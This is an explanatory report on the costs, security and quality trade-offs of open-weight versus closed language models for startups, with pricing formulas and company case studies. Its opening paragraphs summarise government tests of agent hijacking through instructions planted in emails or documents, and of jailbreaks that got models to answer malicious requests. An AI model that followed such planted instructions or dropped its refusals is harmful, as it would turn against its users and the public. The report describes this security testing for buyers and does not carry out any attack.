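Attackers can plant instructions in emails or documents to divert an AI agent from its user's task. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. With one common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

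GLM-5.2 did much better in 2026. None of the 31 published hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious cybersecurity requests, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

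For a startup whose agents handle customer records, the hijacking rates matter more than the jailbreaking rates. Refusals protect the public from malicious users, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those refusals. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warned that versions sold by Zhipu, DeepSeek or other hosts might behave differently, especially in security tests. A startup that buys from a host should therefore test that host's version.

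### A test from cancer medicine

General benchmarks don't show whether a few extra points are worth paying for in a particular profession. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 cancer care decisions, 1,586 drawn from American treatment guidelines and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer. A program that used no AI model marked the answers, and two oncologists who checked a sample of 225 verdicts largely agreed with them.

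Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the guideline questions, answering 37.2% correctly for $20.68. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5 answered 32.2% correctly for $2.07. Sonnet's tokens cost four to six and a half times as much as GLM-5's, but its total bill was ten times as high because it also used more tokens. The open-weight model therefore saved more than token prices suggested, unlike in the comparison of K3 and Sol, where it saved less.

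Sonnet answered about 79 more guideline questions correctly than GLM-5. Even if the whole price difference is attributed to those answers, each one cost about 24 cents. That is very little compared with the harm of a wrong cancer treatment, but it would be a lot for sorting support emails. Both models got most of the questions wrong, so neither is fit to decide alone. On 35.7% of the guideline questions, none of the nine models gave the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues recommend passing such decisions to a doctor.

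Below Sonnet, five models scored between 30.2% and 32.5%, too close to separate statistically. Zhang and colleagues class four of them as open-weight, and the fifth was GPT-5.5, whose output tokens cost roughly 10 to 25 times as much as theirs. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also committed to an unsafe course of action three to five times as often as the other seven models.

Sonnet alone was right on 34.2% of all the questions, guidelines and cases combined, while at least one of Sonnet and the open-weight MiniMax M2.7 was right on 45.3%. M2.7's output tokens cost less than a tenth as much as Sonnet's. A hospital or a startup would gain from using both models only if it could tell which of the two answers to trust.

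Zhang and colleagues bought V4-Pro through OpenRouter at $0.435 and $0.87 per million tokens, exactly a quarter of the prices CAISI used that spring. If cached input was discounted by the same proportion, V4-Pro would have cost less than GPT-5.4 mini in all seven of CAISI's comparisons. Cost comparisons can go out of date within weeks or depend on where the buyer gets the model.

### How far open-weight models trail

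Testers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first performed as well. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to eight months.

| Source | Open-weight model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | nine benchmarks in four fields | about 6 months |
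| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models | Mozilla's comparison | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | one index covering several years | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | the same index | 175 days |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is for a newer model, so the two estimates don't show a clear trend since then. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* adds that the Chinese models were far cheaper to use. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a talk on Artificial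 Analysis's data, puts the lag at roughly three to nine months since mid-2023.

Estimates of the lag differ partly because it shrinks when a strong open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one. The lag also depends on the test. K3 was three points behind the leader on the July index, but in joint tests UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind the leading American models in cybersecurity, though ahead of GLM-5.2.

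With a lag of six months, a startup whose product worked on the best closed model in the spring can probably run it on an open-weight model by the autumn, but a startup that needs the best current model can't. The lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability, because closed models improve quickly. V4-Pro was eight months behind, and GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were fourteen times higher.

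### What the tests miss

CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models had solved, but customers also pay for failures. If a worker on $60 an hour needs five minutes to fix each failed task, a failure costs $5. In July, K3 was ten cents cheaper per task than Sol, so it would lose that advantage if it failed on two more tasks in a hundred.

Buyers may also value qualities that test scores don't measure. Weeks after GLM-5.2 came out, AI researchers were still using it because it was fast and simple to work with, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). Some ran it on their own machines to make it faster than any public service.

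The same weights can also perform differently from one host to another. Artificial Analysis reruns three tests on each host's copy of a model such as gpt-oss-120b and compares the results with those of a reference copy. Some hosts' copies are less accurate because the hosts compress the model or use different default settings, and the developer's published scores don't reflect this.

Prompt wording also affects scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt recommended by Zhipu that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower, a bigger drop than the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on any of the three mathematics tests. Zhang and colleagues gave all nine models identical prompts. That is fair for a comparison, but engineers working on a real product spend months fitting prompts to one model. A startup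 that switches to a cheaper model without redoing that work may get worse results than either set of testers did.

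## Calculating what a startup pays

At November 2026 prices, a startup has to generate billions of tokens a month before renting accelerators becomes cheaper than buying tokens. Below that volume, its bill depends on which model and seller it chooses, how often the model fails and how much each failure costs to fix. A few short formulas cover both cases. In the examples, the rents and token prices come from sellers, while the wages, traffic and failure rates are illustrative.

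### Renting an accelerator

The cost of a token on a rented accelerator is the hourly rent divided by the tokens the machine actually produces in that hour:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × hourly rent ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second × utilisation)

Suppose an accelerator rents for $2.50 an hour and can generate 2,000 tokens a second. At full load it produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $0.35 per million. The cost per million rises to $0.39 at 90% utilisation and $1.16 at 30%.

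A rent of $2.50 an hour is now low for an H100. In mid-October 2026, the average rent customers paid was $2.74 on one index, while the median advertised rent was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found a median in November of $3.92 for an H100 rented on demand and $3.26 for one reserved in advance. At $3.92, the example comes to $0.60 per million tokens at 90% utilisation and $1.81 at 30%. Shopping around also matters, since listings for the newer H200 ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour.

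Utilisation depends on how many requests arrive. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured this by sending requests at different rates to Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's small models, on a single H100. Each request had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output. Patil used Microsoft's price of $6.98 an hour, and the table also shows the results at Sarı's median rent.

| Requests per second | Utilisation | Cost per million output tokens at $6.98 an hour | At $3.92 an hour | Typical wait for the first token |
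|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $7.60 | $4.27 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | 20% | $1.54 | $0.86 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | 39% | $0.79 | $0.44 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | 84% | $0.37 | $0.21 | 0.1 seconds |
| 50 | 98% | $0.32 | $0.18 | 0.4 seconds |
| 200 | 100% | $0.31 | $0.17 | 3.7 seconds |

One request a second adds up to 86,400 a day, or about 4,300 users who each send 20. That load uses only 4% of the accelerator's capacity, so each token costs 24 times as much as at full load. Nvidia's monitoring tool can still show high utilisation, because it measures how much of the time the chip is doing any work at all.

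Full load is not a realistic target either. Patil set a latency limit that an interactive product might promise its customers, under which 99% of requests get their first token within 0.3 seconds and later tokens follow at a steady pace. Llama 3.1 8B could meet it at 25 requests a second but not at 50. Meeting the same limit nearly doubled the lowest possible cost of serving Mixtral, a larger model that needed two H100s.

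These costs are somewhat too high for products that repeatedly send similar text, because Patil turned off the caching of earlier input. They are too low for a startup that would leave one H100 idle, since Microsoft rents them in pairs and Patil charged each single-accelerator test for half the pair, assuming someone else was using the other half.

### The volume at which self-hosting pays

Patil's costs are per million output tokens and include the input, whereas sellers price input and output separately. With two input tokens for each output token, a seller's equivalent price is its output price plus twice its input price. For GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, which comes to $0.70. The same calculation gives $7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, using the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, and $14 for GPT-6.2 Sol,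 using those in OpenAI's *Flagship models*. DeepInfra, an inference host, lists DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash at $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output on its *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* page, which comes to $1.80.

Patil concluded that self-hosting Llama 3.1 8B costs less than using closed models even below one request a second. But the closed models in that comparison were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can do far more than a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters. Self-hosting at the median rent needs a steady six requests a second, or 16 million a month, to break even with GPT-6 Luna, before counting the cost of paying someone to look after the server.

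Somebody has to choose the model, install it, test it, update the software and answer the alarm at night. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, told Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that a company has to settle many such questions before it starts. If this takes a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $240,000 a year, it adds $5,000 a month. An H100 at $3.92 an hour adds $2,862. The break-even volume is then

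monthly volume = (engineering + rent) ÷ price per token

as long as one server can handle the load. The server in the first example can generate 5.3 billion tokens a month. Replacing Haiku 4.5 at $7 per million takes 1.1 billion output tokens a month, about a fifth of its capacity. Replacing V4.1-Flash at DeepInfra's price takes 4.4 billion, or 83% of it.

Once the startup needs several servers, rent grows with volume, and only the margin on each token pays for the engineer:

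monthly volume = engineering ÷ (price per token − rent per token)

GLM-5.3-Flash, Zhipu's cheap open-weight model, costs $0.80 per million output tokens at its launch price, including the cost of input. Renting servers to run it costs $0.60 per million at 90% utilisation, a saving of about 20 cents per million. To break even, the startup needs about 25 billion tokens a month, spread over five or six servers.

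The table shows the monthly bill at four volumes. The bill at the highest volume includes a second and third server to keep utilisation below 90%.

| Option | 10 million output tokens | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $140 | $1,400 | $14,000 | $140,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $70 | $700 | $7,000 | $70,000 |
| V4.1-Flash from DeepInfra | $18 | $180 | $1,800 | $18,000 |
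| GLM-5.3-Flash from Zhipu | $8 | $80 | $800 | $8,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $7 | $70 | $700 | $7,000 |
| Small model on rented H100s, with engineering | $7,900 | $7,900 | $7,900 | $13,600 |

An API price cut can move the break-even point before a startup has finished setting up its server. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. The volume at which running a server becomes cheaper than the API rose from about 1 billion output tokens a month to almost 5 billion, nearly everything one server can produce. A startup that leased an H100 for a year in early July would probably have regretted it by August. At GPT-6 Luna's price, the break-even volume is over 50 billion.

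A startup that buys its own hardware still needs high volume to recover the cost. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculated how long an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, takes to pay for itself by running small models in place of cheap closed ones. At 1 million tokens a day, it takes 8,772 days, or 24 years. At 30 million a day, the same calculation gives under ten months. These figures include only hardware and electricity, at January 2026 prices and for short requests. Feeding long documents to the model makes the period 5 to 30 times longer.

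OpenAI and Anthropic charge half price for batches of requests that can wait for spare capacity. Doubleword, another host, does the same, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. A startup that reads invoices overnight should therefore compare the price of a rented server with half the seller's usual price.

### Machines for larger models

The calculation so far assumes a model that fits on one accelerator. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for companies adopting language models, multiplies the hourly rent by the number of accelerators the model needs. The memory of each accelerator sets the minimum, and the number also depends on how many tokens per second one copy of the model can serve.

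| Model | Memory needed | Smallest machine | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, compressed to 4 bits | 14 GB | one RTX 5090 | $0.72 | $530 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 167 GB | two H200s | $9.22 | $6,700 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, compressed to 4 bits | 416 GB | several accelerators | $9.52 | $6,900 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 960 GB | eight H200s | $36.88 | $26,900 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, at 16 bits | 1,664 GB | eight B300s | $46.72 | $34,100 |
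| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | eight B300s | $74.56 | $54,400 |

The V4.1-Flash figures come from Spheron and the sizes of V4-Flash and V4-Pro from Yotta Labs (2026), both companies that rent out accelerators. The other rents are multiples of Sarı's medians, which is why eight B300s cost more in the last row than in the one above. By late November the going rate for a B300 had reached $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, the rent for Kimi K3 would be about $63,000 a month.

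V4.1-Flash takes more memory than its 552 billion parameters suggest, because it has another 196 billion in a lookup table for short runs of words, as vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* guide explains. Most buyers don't need to load everything at 16 bits, since DeepInfra serves the model at 8 bits.

A startup renting Spheron's eight B300s would need to generate 19 billion output tokens a month, or 7,200 a second around the clock, to match DeepInfra's price of $1.80 per million. A product that must not go down also needs a second server in case the first fails, which doubles the rent without adding traffic. Buying tokens from a host avoids both problems, because thousands of other customers share the machine.

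*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) prices a server of 16 A100s for running Kimi K2, Moonshot's 1-trillion-parameter model, at $240,000. At 800 tokens a second, the server would produce 507 million tokens in a month of working hours. Spread over three years, the purchase comes to $13 per million tokens before electricity, or about $3 if the server runs around the clock. Doubleword sells output from V4-Pro, a larger model, for $3.96 per million tokens.

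Large machines can also be hard to get. In November, 15% of the B200 listings and 10% of the B300 listings that Sarı checked were marked as available, compared with 30% of the H100 listings. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows H100s sold out for on-demand rental from February to April 2026.

### Long jobs and cached input

Two tokens of input for each token of output is a fair ratio for a chatbot but far too low for an agent. For example, an agent might read 1 million tokens, 900,000 of them from cache, and write 20,000. The table includes the 25% extra that the closed providers charge to store new input in the cache. The price of Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the DeepSeek prices are off-peak rates.

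| Model and seller | New input, per million | Cached input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $10.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $2.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $1.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.08 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.25 | $0.10 | $5.00 | $0.32 |
| V4.1-Flash from DeepInfra | $0.30 | $0.06 | $1.20 | $0.11 |
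| GPT-6 Luna | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.03 |
| V4.1-Flash from DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.03 |

DeepInfra charges twice as much as DeepSeek for new input and output, but twenty times as much for cached input, so the job costs almost four times as much there. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* page lists another host at $0.195 for input and $0.66 for output, close to DeepSeek's rates. A startup building agents should compare cached-input prices first.

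The table uses the same token counts for every model. Models differ a good deal in how many tokens they generate, as Artificial Analysis's tests of Kimi K3 showed, so a startup should replace these counts with ones from its own logs as soon as it has them.

### The cost of failures

A failed task has to be done again, usually by a person. The expected cost of a task is therefore

expected cost = model cost + chance of failure × cost of repair

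Suppose one model costs $0.10 per task and succeeds 85% of the time, while another costs $1.00 and succeeds 95% of the time. If fixing a failed task costs $5, the cheap model comes to $0.85 per task and the expensive one to $1.25. If a fix costs $20, they come to $3.10 and $2.00. The two models cost the same when a fix costs $9, which is the difference in price ($0.90) divided by the difference in success rates (0.10).

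On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reports scores of 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 42.5% for Opus 5.5. If both models used the tokens in the job above, Fable would cost 90 cents more per task. Dividing that by the difference in scores, as before, shows that Fable would be worth buying when a failure costs more than about $10 to repair. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

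The formula assumes that somebody notices the failure. If one failure in ten slips through and costs the startup $100 in refunds, the average failure costs $14.50 instead of $5, and the expensive model wins. Noticing failures also costs money when a person has to read every answer. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, give a formula for this in their study of AI tools that look for security flaws. They add the cost of checking every result to the cost of producing it, then divide by the number that turn out to be genuine:

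cost per good result = (model cost + checking cost) ÷ share that are good

If a person paid $60 an hour spends two minutes checking each answer, the cheap model costs $2.47 per good result and the expensive one $3.16. With ten minutes of checking, they cost $11.88 and $11.58. In this example, the expensive model costs less per good result once checking costs more than about $7.50 per answer, because each bad answer wastes the checker's time as well as the tokens.

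When software can check the answers, the cheap model can try again after a failure. If attempts were independent, allowing one retry would raise the success rate to 97.8% at an average cost of 11.5 cents, making the cheap model both less expensive and more reliable than the expensive one. But attempts usually aren't independent, because a model that fails a question once will often fail it again, so a startup should measure the success rate of second attempts before relying on them.

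### Routing between models

A startup can use both models, letting the small one try everything and passing the hard requests on:

expected cost = small-model cost + share passed on × large-model cost + cost of misjudged requests

Without the last term, routing between the two models above looks cheaper than using the large model alone until 90% of requests are passed on to it. If 20% are passed on, the bill is $0.30 per request instead of $1.00.

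A router can waste a dollar by passing on a request that the small model had already answered correctly, or leave a failure to repair by keeping one that it got wrong. The table covers 100 requests, with repairs at $5 each, and assumes that the five requests the large model fails are among the 15 that the small model fails. Both routers pass on 20 requests, but the good router's 20 include 12 of the small model's failures, while the random router's include only 3.

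| Policy | Model cost | Failures left | Repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | $10 | 15 | $75 | $85 |
| Large model only | $100 | 5 | $25 | $125 |
| Good router | $30 | 7 | $35 | $65 |
| Random router | $30 | 13 | $65 | $95 |

The random router is worse than no router. A router that sends 20 requests to the large model must catch more than six of the fifteen failures to beat the small model alone. The good router is cheaper than the large model as long as a repair costs less than $35. Above that, its two extra failures cost more than the $70 it saves.

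Switching models in the middle of a long job adds a cost that the formula doesn't include, because the new model has none of the earlier text in its cache. Reading a 200,000-token history with Opus 5.5 costs $1.00 the first time, but rereading it from cache costs $0.04. Routing therefore suits separate short requests better than long conversations, and an agent should probably choose its model at the start of a job.

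### Post-training

Post-training can let a small model do a narrow job that would otherwise need a larger one. Compute is often the smallest part of the cost. At $3.92 an hour, the 7 GPU-hours that s1 took would cost about $27 today, and the 3,900 hours for VibeThinker-1.5B would cost about $15,000. Examples written by people cost more than a run like s1's. If an expert paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes on each example, a thousand examples cost $15,000.

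The startup has to repeat much of the work whenever a better base model appears. It can keep its examples, but it has to train the new model, test it and adjust the product around it. If this takes the $240,000-a-year engineer two weeks, twice a year, it costs about $18,500 a year. Spreading the cost of the examples over two years adds $7,500 a year, for a total of about $2,200 a month. This raises the break-even volume in the earlier comparison with Haiku 4.5 from 1.1 billion to 1.4 billion output tokens a month.

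A startup that post-trains a model may also have to pay for idle machines again. Many customers can share the machines running a standard model, but only one startup uses its private version. Some hosts keep the machines shared by loading the startup's version as a small set of adjustments on top of a common base model, while others rent the startup a dedicated machine by the hour.

OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing customers' fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models. A startup that wants to train a model on its own examples now has a stronger reason to choose an open-weight one, even if that never saves it money on tokens.

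### From model cost to gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Those costs used to be small for software companies, but an AI product adds one that grows with every use. The more of its revenue a startup spends on tokens, the more a change in token price affects its margin. If the price halves, a startup that spends 40% of its revenue on models gains 20 percentage points of margin, while one that spends 8% gains 4.

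Suppose a startup charges $40 a month, each customer runs 30 of the agent jobs described above, and hosting, support and payment fees come to $8.

| Model | Model cost per customer | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $32.40 | −1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $16.20 | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $9.45 | 56% |
| V4.1-Flash from DeepInfra | $3.24 | 72% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.95 | 78% |

ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* (2026) surveyed about 300 executives who build AI products and found that they expected an average gross margin of about 52% in 2026. To reach that margin, the startup in the example could spend at most 37 cents on each job. The figure is a forecast by people with reason to be optimistic, and ICONIQ invests in some of the companies surveyed.

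A flat subscription is much safer to offer on a low-cost model, because a few heavy users can sharply reduce the margin on an expensive one, and an estimate based on typical usage misses them. If one customer in ten runs 300 jobs a month instead of 30, the average rises to 57. The margin then falls from 40% to 3% on GPT-6.2 Sol, but only from 72% to 65% on V4.1-Flash.

If the startup's own staff repair failed jobs, the margin should include that cost too. At $5 per repair, repairs would cost $22.50 per customer if GPT-6 Luna failed 15% of jobs, and $7.50 if GPT-6.2 Sol failed 5%. The margin would be about 21% with either model, even though their token bills differ by a factor of 17.

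### The cheapest option for each kind of work

For a startup that uses less than about a billion output tokens a month, buying tokens is almost always cheapest. The choice between open-weight and closed models depends on the job. If software can check the work, as with sorting messages or pulling fields out of documents, the startup should use the cheapest model that passes its own tests. In late 2026 that could as easily be GPT-6 Luna as an open-weight model, because their prices are close.

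On long tasks where a failure takes an hour of a lawyer's or engineer's time, a success rate even a few points higher saves more in labor than a frontier model adds in token costs. A startup that has both easy and hard requests, and can reliably tell them apart, does best by sending the easy ones to a low-cost model and the hard ones to a frontier model.

Self-hosting becomes worth pricing at around a billion output tokens a month, if a small model can replace one that costs $7 or more per million. The threshold rises to over 4 billion if the alternative is a hosted open-weight model at $1.80, and to more traffic than most startups will ever have if it is GPT-6 Luna. Iz Beltagy, who directs AI research at the Allen Institute for AI, told Kulp that open models become a "no-brainer" to consider once a company has decent traffic and data from its users. This is a better argument for post-training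 than for renting GPUs, because a startup can use the data to train a small model to take over a large one's work. Steady traffic also helps. A startup whose customers all work the same eight hours needs overnight jobs to keep its GPUs busy for the other sixteen.

Some startups will self-host at a loss to win a hospital or bank that requires its data to stay in-house. Small models keep the extra cost low, since an RTX 5090 that can hold Qwen3.8-27B rents for about $530 a month, while a machine that can hold Kimi K3 rents for more than $50,000.

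## What companies report after building on open weights

Lindy, a San Francisco startup with about 25 staff, says that moving from Anthropic's models to one of DeepSeek's cut the cost of most of its AI work by about 90%. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, says it halved its AI spending, though only partly by changing models. Other companies have looked at open-weight models and stayed with closed ones. Whether switching saves money depends largely on how the token bill compares with the wages of the people who have to make the new model work.

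Company reports describe how a new model does with real customers, which benchmarks and formulas miss. But the figures are the companies' own, and a company has more reason to announce a success than a failure. The table covers four companies that have used open-weight models.

| Company | Work | Models before and after | Who runs the new model | Reported saving | Reported quality | Who reported it |
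|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy | Email and calendar assistant | Claude Sonnet and Gemini, then DeepSeek V4-Flash | Atlas Cloud, an American host | About 90% on the traffic it moved | About level, after work on the prompts | Founder and a staff engineer |
| Coinbase | Engineers' AI tools | OpenAI and Anthropic, then GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 as defaults | Accounts differ | About half of all AI spending, from several measures | No figure | Chief executive |
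| Cursor | Coding agent | Mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, then also its own Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | Fireworks AI, an inference host | No figure, but customers pay a tenth of Claude Opus 4.6's token price | Between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on Cursor's own test | Its research team |
| Airbnb | Customer service | Qwen, earlier model not reported | Not reported | No figure | "Good" | Chief executive |

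### Lindy's move to DeepSeek

Lindy sells an assistant that writes emails, manages calendars and prepares meetings. Its founder, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that Anthropic had become Lindy's largest expense, bigger than its payroll. In June 2026 he announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4. He called it "10x cheaper" and said the move had saved millions of dollars.

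That saving is plausible. If 25 people cost an average of $150,000 a year, the payroll is $3.75 million, and cutting an Anthropic bill of the same size by 90% would save about $3.4 million a year.

Lindy moved most of its traffic to V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, according to *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* by Škvorc, one of its engineers. Claude Sonnet still runs when a customer chooses it or when a job needs a stronger model. Crivello's claim that Lindy moved everything is therefore too strong, though it may refer to the traffic Lindy had meant to move, all of which went to DeepSeek. The 90% saving also applies only to that traffic. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI* (2026) gives a saving of about 95%.

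At V4-Flash's list prices before August, the same tokens would cost 95% to 98% less than at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2025 prices, a larger saving than Lindy's. Lindy may have saved less because some of its old traffic ran on Gemini, because its host charges more than DeepSeek does, or because the new model uses more tokens.

Lindy first replayed real tasks on several models, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. The same model scored differently at different hosts, and Škvorc suspects that some hosts had compressed it or had faulty serving software. The engineers then used an automatic tool to rewrite their prompts until V4-Flash roughly matched the old scores. They gave V4-Flash to a small share of users, including Lindy's own employees, and gradually increased the share. They tracked how many customers stayed, because someone who finds an assistant slightly worse may use it less without complaining.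 Škvorc says this effect takes at least a few weeks to show up.

If two engineers, each on $240,000 a year, spent three months on this work, it would have cost $120,000 in salaries. Savings of $3.4 million a year would repay that in about two weeks.

The accounts differ on quality. Crivello, in an announcement quoted by Tunguz, mentions an increase in performance. Škvorc says only that the scores roughly matched, and 凤凰网 reports an equal success rate and slightly slower responses. Lindy has not published its retention figures, which would be the best evidence.

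凤凰网 also points out that DeepSeek earns nothing from this. The weights are free, and Lindy pays Atlas Cloud for computing. DeepSeek's price rise in August therefore did not automatically raise Lindy's bill.

### Coinbase's several measures

On 26 June 2026, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, described on X how the company was controlling its AI costs (Trivium China, *US tech firms is cost-optimizing AI spend with Chinese models*, 2026). He wrote that Coinbase was "experimenting with defaulting to" open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 (Econdash, *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*). Engineers could still choose any other model. Spending had halved while token use kept rising, according to The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*.

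Besides setting new defaults, Coinbase uses software that picks a model for each request. It also tells engineers to start a new session for each new task so that the model has less to reread. Everyone's usage is visible, and Armstrong expects more results from those who spend more.

Caching may have mattered as much as the choice of model. The share of input that Coinbase's systems found in cache rose from 5% to 60%. If cached input costs a tenth as much as new input, the average price of input falls by 52%:

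0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 = 0.955 of the full price before

0.60 × 0.1 + 0.40 = 0.46 of the full price after

Coding agents read far more than they write, so that change could have halved the cost per token even with the same model. Coinbase has not said how much each measure saved, so its result is weak evidence about open weights. It does show how much a company can save before changing suppliers.

Accounts also differ on who runs the models. 凤凰网 reports that Coinbase runs them on its own servers. Armstrong's post mentions only an internal gateway, software that can pass requests to models on Coinbase's own servers or on an outside host's.

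Uber has published a more useful figure, the cost of a finished piece of work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the most expensive open-weight model Uber tried for code review cost $0.30 per review, while the closed models cost between $0.50 and $2.50. That open-weight model was therefore 40% cheaper than the cheapest closed model and 88% cheaper than the most expensive one. These figures don't include the cost of any bugs that a cheaper model missed.

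Engineers at LegalZoom, an online legal services company, write that almost nobody measures the cost of a completed task. They built a gateway that connects to more than 400 models from over 60 providers, and concluded that being able to switch models is worth little on its own. Without a cost per task, they couldn't tell which model to switch to.

### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Cursor is a code editor in which AI agents write and change programs. The Decoder reports that its annualised revenue reached $3 billion by the end of April 2026 and that it relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies sell rival coding tools. In March, Cursor released its own model, Composer 2, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens (Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026)), a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

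Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose a base model. The team compared Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 on three tests: knowledge of programming libraries, keeping track of a file through many edits, and predicting the text of Cursor's private code. DeepSeek V3.2 was best on the last two. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which was best on library knowledge (83.2%, against 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2), partly because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The team ignored scores on agent benchmarks because later training changes them so much.

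Cursor then trained the model in two stages, first continuing Kimi K2.5's pre-training on a large body of text that was mostly code. To check that this was worthwhile, the team trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of the same training. The versions that predicted code better afterwards gained more from the second stage.

In the second stage, Cursor used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in a copy of the environment its customers use. It left out one step of DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero, dividing by the group's standard deviation, because that step turns tiny differences in behaviour into large rewards and penalties when all the attempts are equally correct.

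Cursor also subtracted a penalty for effort, so that the model would answer easy requests quickly:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x is the amount of work done, counted in tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Suppose k is 1 and q is 0.5. The penalty rises from 0 to 2 over the first 3 units of work, but needs 19 units to rise from 16 to 18. An extra step therefore adds about six times as much to the penalty on a short job as on a long one.

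A second problem is that, on long jobs, the model's working text eventually exceeds what it can read at once. Cursor trained Composer 2 to stop, summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The reward for the finished task also applies to the summaries, so the model learns what to keep. According to VentureBeat, Cursor reports that this method causes half as many errors from shortening the text as a carefully written summarisation prompt, and uses a fifth of the tokens.

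| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

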